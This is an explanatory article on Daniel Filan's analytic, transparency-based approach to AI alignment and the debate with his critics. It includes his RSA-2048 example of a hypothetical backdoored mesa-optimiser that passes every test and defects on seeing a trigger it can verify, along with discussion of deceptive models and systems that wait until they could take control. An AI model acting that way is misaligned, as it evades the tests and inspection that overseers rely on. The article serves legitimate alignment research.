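# Daniel Filan's "analytic perspective" on AI alignment

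## What did Filan propose?

The analytic perspective is an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, set it out on 1 March 2020 in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Filan wanted people to understand the systems that developers build well enough that nobody would release a dangerous one. He thought most alignment researchers started from a design for a safe system, but he had no such design.

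### Networks, training and deployment

He had neural networks in mind. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of simple units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from other neurons by weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. For example, a network can take the pixels of a photograph as input and output numbers that represent "cat" or "dog". In a feedforward network, the numbers travel one way, from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so earlier inputs affect how it handles later ones.

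Most of the network's parameters are weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. To train the network, developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. They do this on many examples or in a simulated environment. After training, they deploy the system, releasing it to act on real inputs with real consequences.

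Training a neural network produces a list of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that happens to work. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper in the philosophy of science, attributes the opacity of these networks to their complex organisation, which no person designed. Networks that behave flexibly in most cases can still fail unpredictably and catastrophically. A developer can know every step of the training and the value of every parameter and still not know how the network reaches its answers.

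### From blueprint to filter

Filan called the usual perspectives on alignment "constructive". In these, researchers start with a blueprint for an aligned system and try to make it more concrete, make the resulting systems more capable, and show that those systems are aligned. One example is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that honest argument wins. Filan wrote that he was not sure how to build an aligned system and had no favourite approach. He called his own perspective "analytic". He wanted himself and others to understand the AI systems that people build, and he hoped that this understanding would act as a "filter" that keeps dangerous systems from being deployed.

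The two perspectives can be used together. In the comments on the post, Filan said he expected somebody to come up with a theory of how to build aligned AI, roughly follow it, and then use some kind of transparency to check whether it had worked. This appealed to him in large part because the check would not depend on which theory the builders followed, as long as they used something close to modern neural network training.

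Filan expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, to consist of parts roughly like neural networks, with a great many parameters. He argued that training would not give enough guarantees about how these systems perform once deployed, where a guarantee can be any strong argument, not just a proof. He also argued that if developers had a simple way to check whether a system would have disastrous consequences, they would use it and would not deploy a system that failed. In his view, researchers could therefore prevent a disaster by supplying the check, even if they had no idea how to build a safe system themselves.

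Filan's argument depends heavily on the premise about developers. He supported it by observing that catastrophes are bad for most people, so developers will presumably not deploy catastrophically terrible systems. This is plausible for a developer who does not know that a system is dangerous, but less so for one who knows the risk and gambles because a rival is close behind. Filan limited his claim accordingly. He was not mainly concerned with research groups that behave badly on purpose, or with uncoordinated releases of several systems that then interact badly, though he thought transparency might help with the latter by showing which interactions to expect.

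Filan wanted developers to be able to tell whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and whether it might try to. He wanted these answers before deployment, since it may be too late once the system has behaved badly. He called this "zero-shot", a machine learning term for doing a task without having seen any examples of it, which in this case would be examples of catastrophes.

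Filan's replies in the comments explain when deployment begins more precisely than the post does. He imagined that during training the system controls no actuators through which it could do catastrophic harm. He counted even a computer screen with a human watching it, or the ability to send things over the internet, as an actuator. The check has to come before the system gains access to any such actuator. He admitted that he was treating the moment it gains access as the end of training, although the two are not identical, and he left it to others to work out when that moment comes for a given system.

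The method also only has to reveal useful information to a system's developers, not to the public. Filan thought this made the problem easier but still difficult. He agreed that other people with a stake in the system should understand it too, but said he did not know how to achieve that without first making it transparent to developers.

### Why tests in simulation fall short

Filan argued against relying on the obvious alternative, which is to test the system thoroughly in simulated situations and deploy it if it behaves well. His first reason was that the world is too complex. He gave the example of Amazon's chief executive, since nobody can simulate every situation a person in that job might face.

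Another difficulty is that the situations depend on the system itself. Once trained, it may be able to influence what it encounters, so that its earlier training situations no longer represent the ones it will meet. Other parts of the world also respond to it. For example, people may change their behaviour to exploit the system, or because they have learned from its predictions. To simulate all this properly, the developers would need to know what the finished system does, which is what they are trying to find out.

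Better simulations might partly solve both problems, but they can't remove the problem in Filan's last example, which involves RSA-2048. This is a number with 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits, from a series that the security company RSA published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which are easy to multiply but so hard to recover from the product that much of the internet's security has depended on that difficulty. Filan wrote that a system being trained in 2020 would never see the factors in training, but would eventually see them in the real world.

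Suppose that training has produced a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, possibly a different one from the objective its developers trained it on. Suppose also that it behaves well until it sees two numbers whose product is RSA-2048, and then acts differently. It could never have found those numbers itself, but it can check them with a single multiplication. The people who build the simulation don't know the factors, so they cannot show them to it, and a false pair would fail the check. A newspaper with a later date would be a simpler cue, but testers could forge one. The mesa-optimiser therefore passes every test. Gradient descent doesn't correct the dangerous behaviour either, because that behaviour never occurs in training and so never produces an error.

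Filan presented this as an imaginable case and did not estimate its probability. It is best read as an existence proof. There is at least one recognisable difference between the world and every simulation of it that the simulations' builders cannot remove, and a system that acts on such a difference will pass any test of its behaviour. However, someone who could read the system's algorithm might find the part that waits for the factors.

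The example still holds. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly factored RSA-2048, although smaller numbers in the series have been factored in quick succession. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896 sixteen days later with the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors, and explained why classical computers still can't factor RSA-2048. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence of it.

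On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not say which cryptography. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times had reported two days earlier that the findings did not break RSA-2048. That report concerns the standard key length rather than the challenge number, but a practical way to factor any number of that length would also factor the challenge number. If someone publishes the challenge number's factors, developers can put them into the next simulation, so this example would no longer work and a longer number would replace it.

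### Mechanistic transparency

If watching a system's behaviour is not enough, we have to examine its internal workings. Of the ways to do this, Filan was most excited about "mechanistic transparency", an idea he had set out two years earlier, also on the Alignment Forum. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group he belonged to, announced that earlier post in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018).

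Filan described tools that take a neural network and output something like pseudocode for the algorithm it implements. Pseudocode sets out a program's steps in order for a human reader, without the details a programming language requires. Developers should be able to understand the result without running the network. It may use high-level operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each has its own pseudocode, and so do the operations within it. Ideally, this breakdown ends at fragments of the original network small enough that a person could understand what each one does with pen and paper within an hour.

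One of two requirements that keep this from being trivial is that the pseudocode must be faithful. If every high-level operation is replaced with its definition, repeatedly until none remain, the result should be the original network, or one so close to it that the differences do not matter. Filan added that, to be safe, developers should deploy the reconstructed network, since that is the one they have an exact explanation for. He also allowed the tools to alter the network slightly to make it easier to analyse, if it still performed about as well.

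The parts also have to make sense to a person. One could accurately describe an image classifier with 256 layers as one function, the first 128 layers, followed by another, the remaining 128, but that description wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Filan wanted an account in which edge detectors help to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and the network combines those in reasonable ways to classify the picture. The description should follow the computation's real divisions. If the network applies the same operation in many places, the pseudocode should define that operation once and reuse it, and ideally people could extract the operation and use it elsewhere.

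Interpretability research tries to make AI systems understandable, and much of it aims to explain why a system gave a particular answer to a particular input. A mechanistic account has to cover how the program behaves on any input, including inputs that nobody has thought to test, which are the ones that matter for a system that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. One commenter on the 2020 post suggested the quicksort sorting algorithm and a small decision tree as examples of mechanistic transparency, and a person showing their work in an exam as an example of something interpretable but not necessarily transparent in this sense. Filan broadly accepted the division, depending on the size of the decision tree.

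Filan did not expect pseudocode to explain every part of a network. He found it hard to describe how he recognises a laptop by sight, but he thought it much easier to describe how he plays Tetris, or even Go, if he could take visual operations such as "there's a laptop there" as given. A network that plays Tetris might likewise have a readable strategy that relies on unreadable recognition steps. Researchers would need other techniques for those steps, such as generating images that show what a neuron responds to. The pseudocode would still show where the unreadable steps are and what the rest of the network uses them for, so developers would know where to focus their tests. Filan hoped that developers could find, for instance, any "deceive the human" subroutine this way, without first having to build a secure environment to test the system in. His critics would most doubt whether anyone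 could do this for a large network without using too many resources.

In January 2023 Filan added a note to the 2018 post saying that the idea was likely influenced by conversations with Chris Olah, a researcher known for work on what happens inside neural networks. The conversations had touched on the difference between standard and "mechanistic" interpretability. Olah's early experiments, which later became a series of papers on "circuits" in networks, had also played a part. Filan apologised for not having made this clear earlier.

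### Two demands on the method

The 2020 post adds conditions on how to obtain the transparency. One is that both the tool and the method of interpreting its output should rest on trusted algorithms. A machine learning system should do either job only if people have already made that system transparent and verified it, because an unverified network that inspects another may itself be wrong or deceptive. Filan allowed verified systems to help people verify others in turn.

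The other condition concerns training. Networks may not be very transparent by default, and Filan thought that it might be hard to design by hand a model that is both very transparent and capable. He took this to be the proper moral of "the bitter lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit computing power end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. So the training itself should produce the transparency, through regularisation. Developers normally minimise the loss on the task alone. With regularisation they minimise

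total loss = task loss + λ × R,

where R measures something undesirable, in this case how opaque the network is, and λ sets how much weight that gets against performance. Gradient descent then pushes the network towards doing the task and being easy to read at the same time. For this to work, R has to be something a computer can calculate again and again during training, and asking a panel of people how well they understand the network at every step would be hopelessly slow. Hence Filan's preference for transparency methods that are simple, "mathematical" and minimally reliant on machine learning. The post itself does not say what R should be. In his replies and his research papers Filan took up modularity, the degree to which a network divides into separate parts.

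He hoped that performance would suffer little or not at all, because networks can often perform well under constraints if they are deep enough. For example, researchers had found that a network can still reach good solutions when its weights are confined to a small subspace of their possible values. Others had trained models under a penalty that kept them close to small decision trees. Another argument was that many different models perform about equally well on the same task, which makes it more likely that one of them is readable. None of this shows that a highly capable system can be readable with little loss of performance, and Filan conceded in the comments that none of these papers was incredibly convincing on its own.

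### Knowing what to look for

Even if transparency tools gave a developer the pseudocode of a powerful system, the developer would still need to know which features of it were dangerous. Filan therefore argued that transparency must be combined with "agent foundations", a theory of what agents should look like and which structural facts about them could lead to undesired behaviour. He used the term broadly, to cover work on mesa-optimisation and methods of detecting which agents are likely to be intelligent or dangerous. He also included utility theory, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some quantity.

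The theory has to apply to real networks, so that a developer can examine a machine learning system and learn to what degree it is an agent and whether it contains anything like beliefs or preferences. This strictly limits how one can define these words, and Filan distinguished three kinds of definition. A structural definition refers to facts about a system that are easily accessible before anyone runs it. A subjective definition refers to what an observer believes or prefers about the system. A performance-based definition refers to facts that one can know only once the system is running.

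Only structural definitions suit a zero-shot check. Subjective definitions do not refer to anything easy to measure, and by the time a developer can apply a performance-based one, the system may already pose a danger. Filan gave the example of a proposal to call something an agent if one cannot usefully predict its behaviour mechanically but can predict it by assuming it nearly optimises some objective. This definition is subjective because what counts as useful depends on who is predicting, and performance-based because the behaviour has to happen before anyone can compare it with the prediction.

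A subjective definition can be reworded so that it technically refers only to facts about the world. For example, "X is dangerous if you are scared of it" can become "X is dangerous if the nearest human, when asked, says that they are scared of it." Filan rejected this sort of conversion because it doesn't help the human decide whether to be scared. He did accept another, which is to work out which circumstances would justify a rational observer in holding each belief, and define the term by those circumstances.

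Filan used temperature as his model. Physicists can define it as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy while its volume and number of particles stay fixed, or T = (∂E/∂S) at constant V and N. Filan classed this definition as subjective because, on one view, entropy measures what an observer does not know about the system's exact state. Temperature can also be defined as the reading on a thermometer that has reached equilibrium with the system. For a rational observer, the two definitions give the same temperature for almost all systems. Filan wanted an equivalent of the thermometer for agency, but he acknowledged that no one had yet found a satisfactory computational definition of notions such as "optimisation" and "belief".

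Definitions by results have a further problem. Under one such definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. Filan had argued in an earlier essay that this is too broad, because it counts a bottle cap as an optimiser for keeping water in a bottle. In *A theory of how alignment research should work* and its accompanying notes, he later found that the definition also excludes some real optimisers. He imagined playing Go well and trying to win, while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by this definition he is not optimising to win, even though he is trying to. A structural definition would instead distinguish Filan from the bottle cap by what happens inside each.

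Filan meant the tools and the theory to develop together. The tools should extract all the information needed to judge a system using the theory. Transparency researchers could look for the problems that the theory predicts will arise from a given training method, and theorists could work out the implications of what existing tools reveal, including problems that nobody had predicted.

A reader asked whether Filan imagined the filter catching every unsafe system. In what he described as a quick answer, he pictured a set of tools that together return one of three verdicts: "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know". For him, the question was how often the tools would have to return "don't know". Analysis tools typically work only for certain types of system, and there are many ways to train a network, so developers would have to make some effort to keep their systems compatible with existing tools.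 His premise that developers heed the check covers a verdict of "dangerous", but not what they would do after a "don't know" about a system that was very expensive to train.

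## What did critics object, and how did Filan reply?

Filan listed several criticisms in the 2020 post, and readers added more in the comments. Many came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field. Shah thought analysing neural networks was useful and that more people should do it, but he doubted Filan's account of how it would prevent a catastrophe. In that account, developers understand a dangerous system mechanistically, notice the danger and decide not to deploy it.

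Shah distinguished two claims. The first is that someone in charge of the world might refuse to deploy any powerful system that nobody understood, because the risk would be too great. The second is that research on transparency will lead real developers to use it, which requires an argument that they can afford to. Filan accepted this standard and wrote that he wouldn't be very excited about the approach if the cost were bound to be prohibitive.

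### The cost of understanding

Shah suggested that even if Filan's research on modularity worked out perfectly, a system that people understood would cost 100 times as much as one that they didn't. Filan agreed that this was probably too expensive. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI had spent several years on one image classifier and was, in Shah's words, "maybe getting close" to a mechanistic understanding of it. Filan thought that if Shah had based his figure on that work, it was too high, because the work had also taught researchers what to look for. Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that an estimate based on OpenAI's work would be far higher.

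Shah estimated that training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Understanding one had taken perhaps ten person-years, which at $250,000 each comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. He thought that including the researchers' time and the search for good training settings might each double the training cost, and that including data collection might multiply it by ten. Even with all three adjustments, understanding the network would cost 1,250 times as much as training it.

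This ratio may change as networks grow. In Shah's best case, a network divides neatly into modules and the work of understanding it grows in proportion to its size. He thought the ratio might then stay the same. Filan objected that training costs grow faster than that, because a larger network needs more computation at each step and probably more steps. To estimate how much faster, he used a recent paper on scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's loss to the resources that go into it. When only the computing budget C limits the model, the loss falls as C^−0.05. When only the number of parameters N limits it, the loss falls as N^−0.08. Setting the two equal gives

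C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, and therefore C ∝ N^1.6.

Filan warned that it was not at all obvious that one could equate the two, but Shah found the result reasonable. A network with 1,000 times as many parameters would then cost about 63,000 times as much to train. If understanding it cost only 1,000 times as much, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 63, to roughly 800.

The ratio falls faster under later scaling laws. In 2022 Shah's Alignment Newsletter Podcast covered DeepMind research which found that a model with a given number of parameters needs significantly more computation than researchers had expected. The research implied that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, so computation grows roughly as N². With this exponent the ratio falls 1,000-fold, to 50. The table applies both exponents to Shah's figures, but only as an illustration, because the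 exponents come from language models and the starting figures from an image classifier.

| Network | Training | Understanding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's image classifier | $50 | $2.5 million | 50,000 |
| 1,000 times the parameters, training grows as N^1.6, understanding as N | $3.2 million | $2.5 billion | 800 |
| 1,000 times the parameters, training grows as N², understanding as N | $50 million | $2.5 billion | 50 |
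| 1,000 times the parameters, both grow as N² | $50 million | $2.5 trillion | 50,000 |

Filan's reply is good but limited. The cost of understanding a network can grow somewhat faster than its number of parameters and still be a shrinking share of the total, as long as it grows more slowly than the cost of training. But the absolute cost still rises. On these figures, developers would pay $2.5 billion to understand a network with several billion parameters, a small one by 2026 standards. Experience or help from AI could reduce that cost considerably, since Shah's estimate assumes that salaried people do the work as slowly as the first team did.

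The more serious disagreement is over whether the effort needed to understand a network would grow only linearly with the number of parts. That requires people to be able to study each new module largely on its own. If they also have to check how every part interacts with every other, the number of pairs to check grows roughly as the square of the number of parts, and the advantage disappears. Shah expected faster-than-linear growth because he thought modules a person could understand would be hard to find even in a network that had them. Filan answered that he was researching how to make networks modular and how to identify their modules, and that this work was "not obviously doomed". That is a reason to continue the research, but not evidence that the effort grows linearly.

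### Spaghetti code

Wei Dai, who created the cryptography library Crypto++, had raised a related objection to Filan's 2018 post on mechanistic transparency. He said that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand somebody else's, especially if the other person hadn't tried to make it understandable. Dai had once completely rewritten a data compression routine because he couldn't find a bug in it. His version was easier to understand but significantly slower.

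Dai guessed that if someone trained a human-level AGI only for capability and then translated it into pseudocode, the result would have too many modules and interactions for any team to understand. He called it "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", the superintelligence being the training process. He thought training for understandability as well would be much harder and perhaps impossible, because having people judge understandability is expensive and understandable code tends to perform worse.

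Filan hoped to avoid the expense by regularising for "some relatively simple quantity that induces understandability", but he did not identify the quantity in his reply. Shah granted that a mathematically defined quantity is easier to program and to reduce with gradient descent, but he saw no reason why a network with a better score should make more sense to a person. Another reader of the 2018 post thought that even with a good mathematical theory of how to divide a network, it might be just as hard to connect the parts to meanings that people recognise.

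Dai suggested a more modest plan than Filan's, in which developers train modules separately and make only the smaller, safety-critical ones transparent. Filan feared that nobody would know how to combine many small modules into an AGI, or that their errors would cascade, while a few large modules would be hard to interpret. He still hoped some people would work on the version with small modules.

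Shah also examined Filan's evidence that networks can be transparent without losing much performance. One paper Filan cited argued that when many models are equally good, some should be readable. Shah compared this to saying that because there are many NBA players, some must be short. Filan pointed out that one NBA player, Muggsy Bogues, was 1.60 metres tall. Shah then said instead that the large number of mammal species doesn't mean some have only one cell. Filan conceded that having many good models doesn't imply that some are readable, but he still found the paper suggestive.

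The evidence from decision trees was also weak. On the task most typical of neural networks, recognising certain consonants in recorded speech, the network scored about 0.95 and the small tree about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Filan agreed that the method didn't work very well, but thought a first attempt might still illustrate what could work. He considered the "circuits" research by Olah's team the most convincing evidence so far, though not totally compelling.

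One reader quoted Dai's objection and asked Filan why he expected training to find a simple AGI. Filan replied that he had some ideas about how to do it, and that few people had thought hard about the problem, so the lack of solutions didn't mean much. He also believed that intelligence has a relatively simple mathematical core, though not every intelligent system has to have it. As evidence he cited progress in probability theory, utility theory and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Filan admitted that he might be biased towards this belief because he started his academic career in Hutter's lab.

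The reader objected that these ideal theories take far too much computation to use, so understanding a real system mostly means understanding its shortcuts. Filan answered that shortcuts can have a mathematical basis too, as they often do in the study of algorithms. He added that people only need to understand the intelligent machines they build. This makes the task smaller, but it helps only if developers can build machines that are both capable and understandable, which Dai doubted.

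Shah thought that systems better than people would be especially hard to understand. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in one game surprised expert players. Filan thought that planning was more likely than image recognition to involve clear mathematical algorithms. If he was right, Shah had based his cost estimate on one of the harder cases. But Filan had no solution for concepts that people do not yet have. He only hoped that once people learned them, they could use them to understand other systems.

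Filan worried less about unfamiliar inputs, because specialists usually know what the inputs to their systems mean. They could therefore understand the first modules and then work through the rest. Shah replied that AI would become superhuman much sooner in fields such as protein folding than in image recognition, so the problem of missing concepts would come up earlier there.

Shah also warned that whatever a simplified description of a module leaves out might be dangerous. Filan proposed retraining the module until it matched the description more closely. He hoped that if developers did this independently for each module, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system perform worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah pointed out that if the description ran fast enough, it could replace the module. He guessed that this would work badly, because even a good description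 leaves things out. Neither had evidence from a large network, but Filan's proposal can be tested module by module.

### Laptops and modules

Shah compared a neural network to a laptop to show how difficult mechanistic transparency is. Engineers design laptops to be understandable and write good teaching material about them, yet Shah didn't think he understood one mechanistically, despite a lot of training in computer science. He would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual gates in its circuits.

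Filan replied that his standard only requires a team to understand the intermediate subsystems and how they combine, and different people can be responsible for different subsystems. It also allows some imprecision. For example, engineers can treat hardware faults as random errors at a fixed rate and still predict the laptop's behaviour well. He thought laptops were transparent enough, by this standard, to the companies that make them. Shah agreed and withdrew the example. He had been thinking of something more like 19th-century scientists trying to understand a modern laptop, though he admitted that this comparison overstated the difficulty.

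Filan was right about what his definition requires, but another commenter's defence of his approach revealed a further problem with the laptop example. The commenter argued that people understand laptops because they developed them gradually over years of research, and that they could come to understand neural networks in the same way. Shah realised that they had read the proposal differently. The commenter imagined developers who build small modules, understand them, and use them to build larger ones until they have an AGI. Shah thought Filan meant that developers train a whole network at once, with regularisation for modularity, and only then try to understand it. He compared this to studying a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had made one.

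Shah accepted that the first process could produce an understandable system, but thought developers who built one module at a time would struggle to compete with those who trained everything together. The second process is closer to what Filan wrote and keeps the advantages of ordinary training, but all of his critics' doubts about finished networks apply to it. A reply in the thread suggested combining the two by training a moderately capable system as a whole, working out what its modules do, and using them when training a more capable one.

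### Judging an arbitrary network

Shah also argued that if it is so hard to tell whether an arbitrary neural network is dangerous, researchers should work on a different problem. He quoted Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". In Hubinger's view, if someone can hand you any model and you have to work out whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". Hubinger thought developers should instead design the training process so that deceptive models don't arise.

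Part of Filan's proposal already addresses this objection. He didn't expect tools to work on every possible network, and he wanted developers to shape training so that the result would be transparent. But training a network to be transparent only makes deception easier to find and doesn't prevent it, so Filan's filter still has to find it. Hubinger's view is also an incomplete argument against the filter, because developers who design training to avoid deception still need a way to tell whether they succeeded.

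Shah listed other ways to prevent a catastrophe, all of which he found more plausible than Filan's. They included laws against building powerful AI, greater caution among researchers, tests for common safety problems, and methods that produce aligned systems. He also mentioned confining AI systems so that they gain nothing from affecting the outside world, and training them to avoid very large effects. He thought transparency research could help with the first four. Filan asked how that research could help if it was as hard as Shah believed.

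Shah answered that researchers could train a system they expected to be deceptive but too weak to take over, and use mechanistic transparency to show that it really was deceptive. This would be more convincing than deceptive behaviour alone, which might only be an odd bug. Researchers could also train small models in test environments and check whether they had learned a forbidden kind of reasoning. Neither use would require understanding the largest models. For other alignment methods, even partial understanding could help an overseer detect what a system knows.

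Filan accepted these uses but questioned another of Shah's suggestions, a law requiring systems above a certain amount of computation to be mechanistically transparent. Shah had argued that research would make such a law cheaper to follow and so easier to pass. Filan replied that if transparency barely worked or was extremely expensive, small improvements would do almost nothing, because other laws would still look better. This reply is sound, and it applies equally to the filter, because developers gain little from a cheaper check if they still can't afford it.

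Shah also thought that training might provide enough guarantees without a separate check. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the system behaves badly, and developers train the system to behave well on them. Filan agreed that this might work, but thought the adversary would need considerable insight into the system to find those inputs. He made a similar point about debate in his post, arguing that debaters need transparency tools to know when their opponents are being deceitful. His case is strongest for rare triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048, which an adversary is unlikely to find without knowing what the network checks for, but this doesn't show that the adversary needs a complete mechanistic account.

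Another commenter questioned whether this was the most useful kind of account. The commenter imagined asking a human and a robot each to explain a chess move. The human says they wanted to be more aggressive and bring out a bishop next. The robot says it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's answer was better for finding mistakes in chess, but the robot's was better for finding mistakes in reasoning and less likely to be made up. The commenter mainly worried that an unusual input would lead an AI to deceive people, and wanted explanations of particular decisions to catch such cases. That could take fewer resources, but Filan wanted assurance before deployment, when nobody knows which inputs the AI will receive.

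### Beliefs, optimisation and very good agents

Filan's own criticisms include two ways the project might be impossible. The information needed to judge a system might not be extractable from a typical neural network in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Or nobody might be able to properly define terms the theory needs, such as "belief" and "optimisation". Filan noted that philosophers had not settled which physical systems carry out which computations.

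Some philosophers have argued that if one can freely choose how a rock's physical states correspond to a program's steps, the rock can count as running almost any program. This is less of a problem for mechanistic transparency than for defining beliefs and goals, because faithful pseudocode has to expand back into the network. A definition of beliefs and goals that is too permissive would apply to everything, so it would be useless as a warning to developers.

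Filan had no solution, but he did not think the theory had to be perfectly precise to be useful. In the comments he said that rationality could probably be made as mathematical as electromagnetism, but that people can reason about and build on theories no more precise than the theory of liberalism. This is a reasonable defence of doing the research. A developer with an imprecise theory would know what sort of thing to look for, but would need a more precise one to reach a dependable verdict of "OK".

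Shah questioned which agents the theory should describe. "Agent foundations" was also the name of a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Shah associated it with ideal agents. He argued that understanding the agents that training produces requires a theory of arbitrary agents. He thought the work of the alignment researcher John Wentworth was far more relevant.

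Filan agreed that a theory of ideal agents alone was not enough, but he thought a theory of very good agents would be, because developers could discard any trained system that didn't qualify as one. This works if the theory includes a structural test that recognises very good agents. Developers then don't need to understand why a particular system failed. But they might have to reject many useful systems, and Filan acknowledged that the more optimistic one is that machine learning will produce very good agents, the better his answer is.

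The approach also depends on future AI resembling current machine learning. Filan thought a general theory of how to make systems transparent would reduce this dependence, and that such a theory should probably start with experiments on existing systems.

### Scaling up slowly

One criticism Filan discussed in his post was that developers could avoid the need for a zero-shot check by starting with simple systems, observing how they behave and gradually making them more powerful, stopping to fix any problem before continuing. Filan rejected this proposal. He argued that at some point developers will use a system of a given power in some domain for the first time, and the problems it causes may increase suddenly, especially if its power does too. He found it plausible that a system slightly smarter than humanity would be far more dangerous than one slightly less smart.

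This is a strong argument against relying on gradual scaling alone. Even if capability grows smoothly, a system that would try to take control only when it expected to succeed could behave well until then. But Filan argued only that such a jump might happen, and developers who scale up slowly would still catch many problems that appear early. They would also have more time to practise using their transparency tools on weaker systems.

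Developers might instead inspect a system's reasoning during training and conclude that its later reasoning will be safe too. Filan objected that the system might reason differently in a different environment.

Shah also pointed out that developers often release systems gradually. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained mostly in simulation. It then played increasingly skilled people, and finally OpenAI let the public play against it over the internet. Shah asked which of these steps counted as deployment. Filan did not choose a step, but he thought it would be irresponsible to release, even gradually, a system capable of causing a catastrophe unless developers had first established that it would not cause one.

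## What did Filan's own experiments show?

Filan's experiments tested whether neural networks divide into separate parts and whether those parts do different jobs. In his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan explained why this matters by contrasting two ways of thinking about a network. In one, its neurons represent features that people recognise, such as edges or wheels. In the other, the network is a computer program with many steps, and some of its internal numbers are more like a program's counters than descriptions of the input. Filan mostly took the second view, which suits the aim of translating networks into pseudocode.

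Programmers can read a large program because they can study each part on its own. If a system can't be divided this way, a person has to consider much of it to understand any one component. Studying a modern network neuron by neuron is impractical because it can have trillions of parameters and a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others.

Filan divided modularity into structural separation, where the network falls into distinct groups of neurons, and functional specialisation, where each group does a particular job. He and his collaborators first looked for separation and then checked the groups for specialisation.

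### Turning a network into a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if a weight connects them. The strength of the line is the size of that weight, ignoring its sign. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, each point is a channel, the set of outputs from one filter.

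A network is clusterable if its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside groups and weak ones between them. The n-cut measures how good a particular division is. For groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of each neuron's lines, summed over the neurons in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share, so a lower value means the groups are less connected to each other.

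Suppose neurons a and b are in one layer and c and d in the next. The weights a–c and b–d are 1, and the weights a–d and b–c are 0.1. Every neuron then has a total connection strength of 1.1, so any pair has a volume of 2.2. If the groups are {a,c} and {b,d}, only the two weak connections link the groups, and the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18. If the groups are {a,d} and {b,c}, the two strong connections link them, and the n-cut is 2/2.2 + 2/2.2, or about 1.82.

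Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for a large graph, so the researchers used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from the table of connection strengths, A, and a diagonal table, D, of each neuron's total strength. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers in the eigenvectors the algorithm computes. It uses these numbers as coordinates and groups neurons that lie close together. In the example, the second eigenvector gives a and c the value 1 and b and d the value −1, which produces the better division.

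All of this uses only the learned weights, so nobody has to run the network. Clusterability is therefore a structural property in Filan's sense.

### Are trained networks clusterable?

A network with mostly near-zero weights is easy to divide even if those weights are arranged randomly, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training has organised the network. The researchers therefore compared each network with copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. If the original has a lower n-cut than its copies, the arrangement of its weights must be the reason.

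In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and his collaborators trained feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images. They then pruned the networks, setting 90% of the weights to zero, because pressure to limit connections may explain why biological systems are modular. They divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

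All 10 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, had a lower n-cut than all their copies. The same was true of 7 of the 10 networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 1 of the 10 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their copies. The CIFAR-10 networks also learned their task poorly, with about 42% accuracy on new images.

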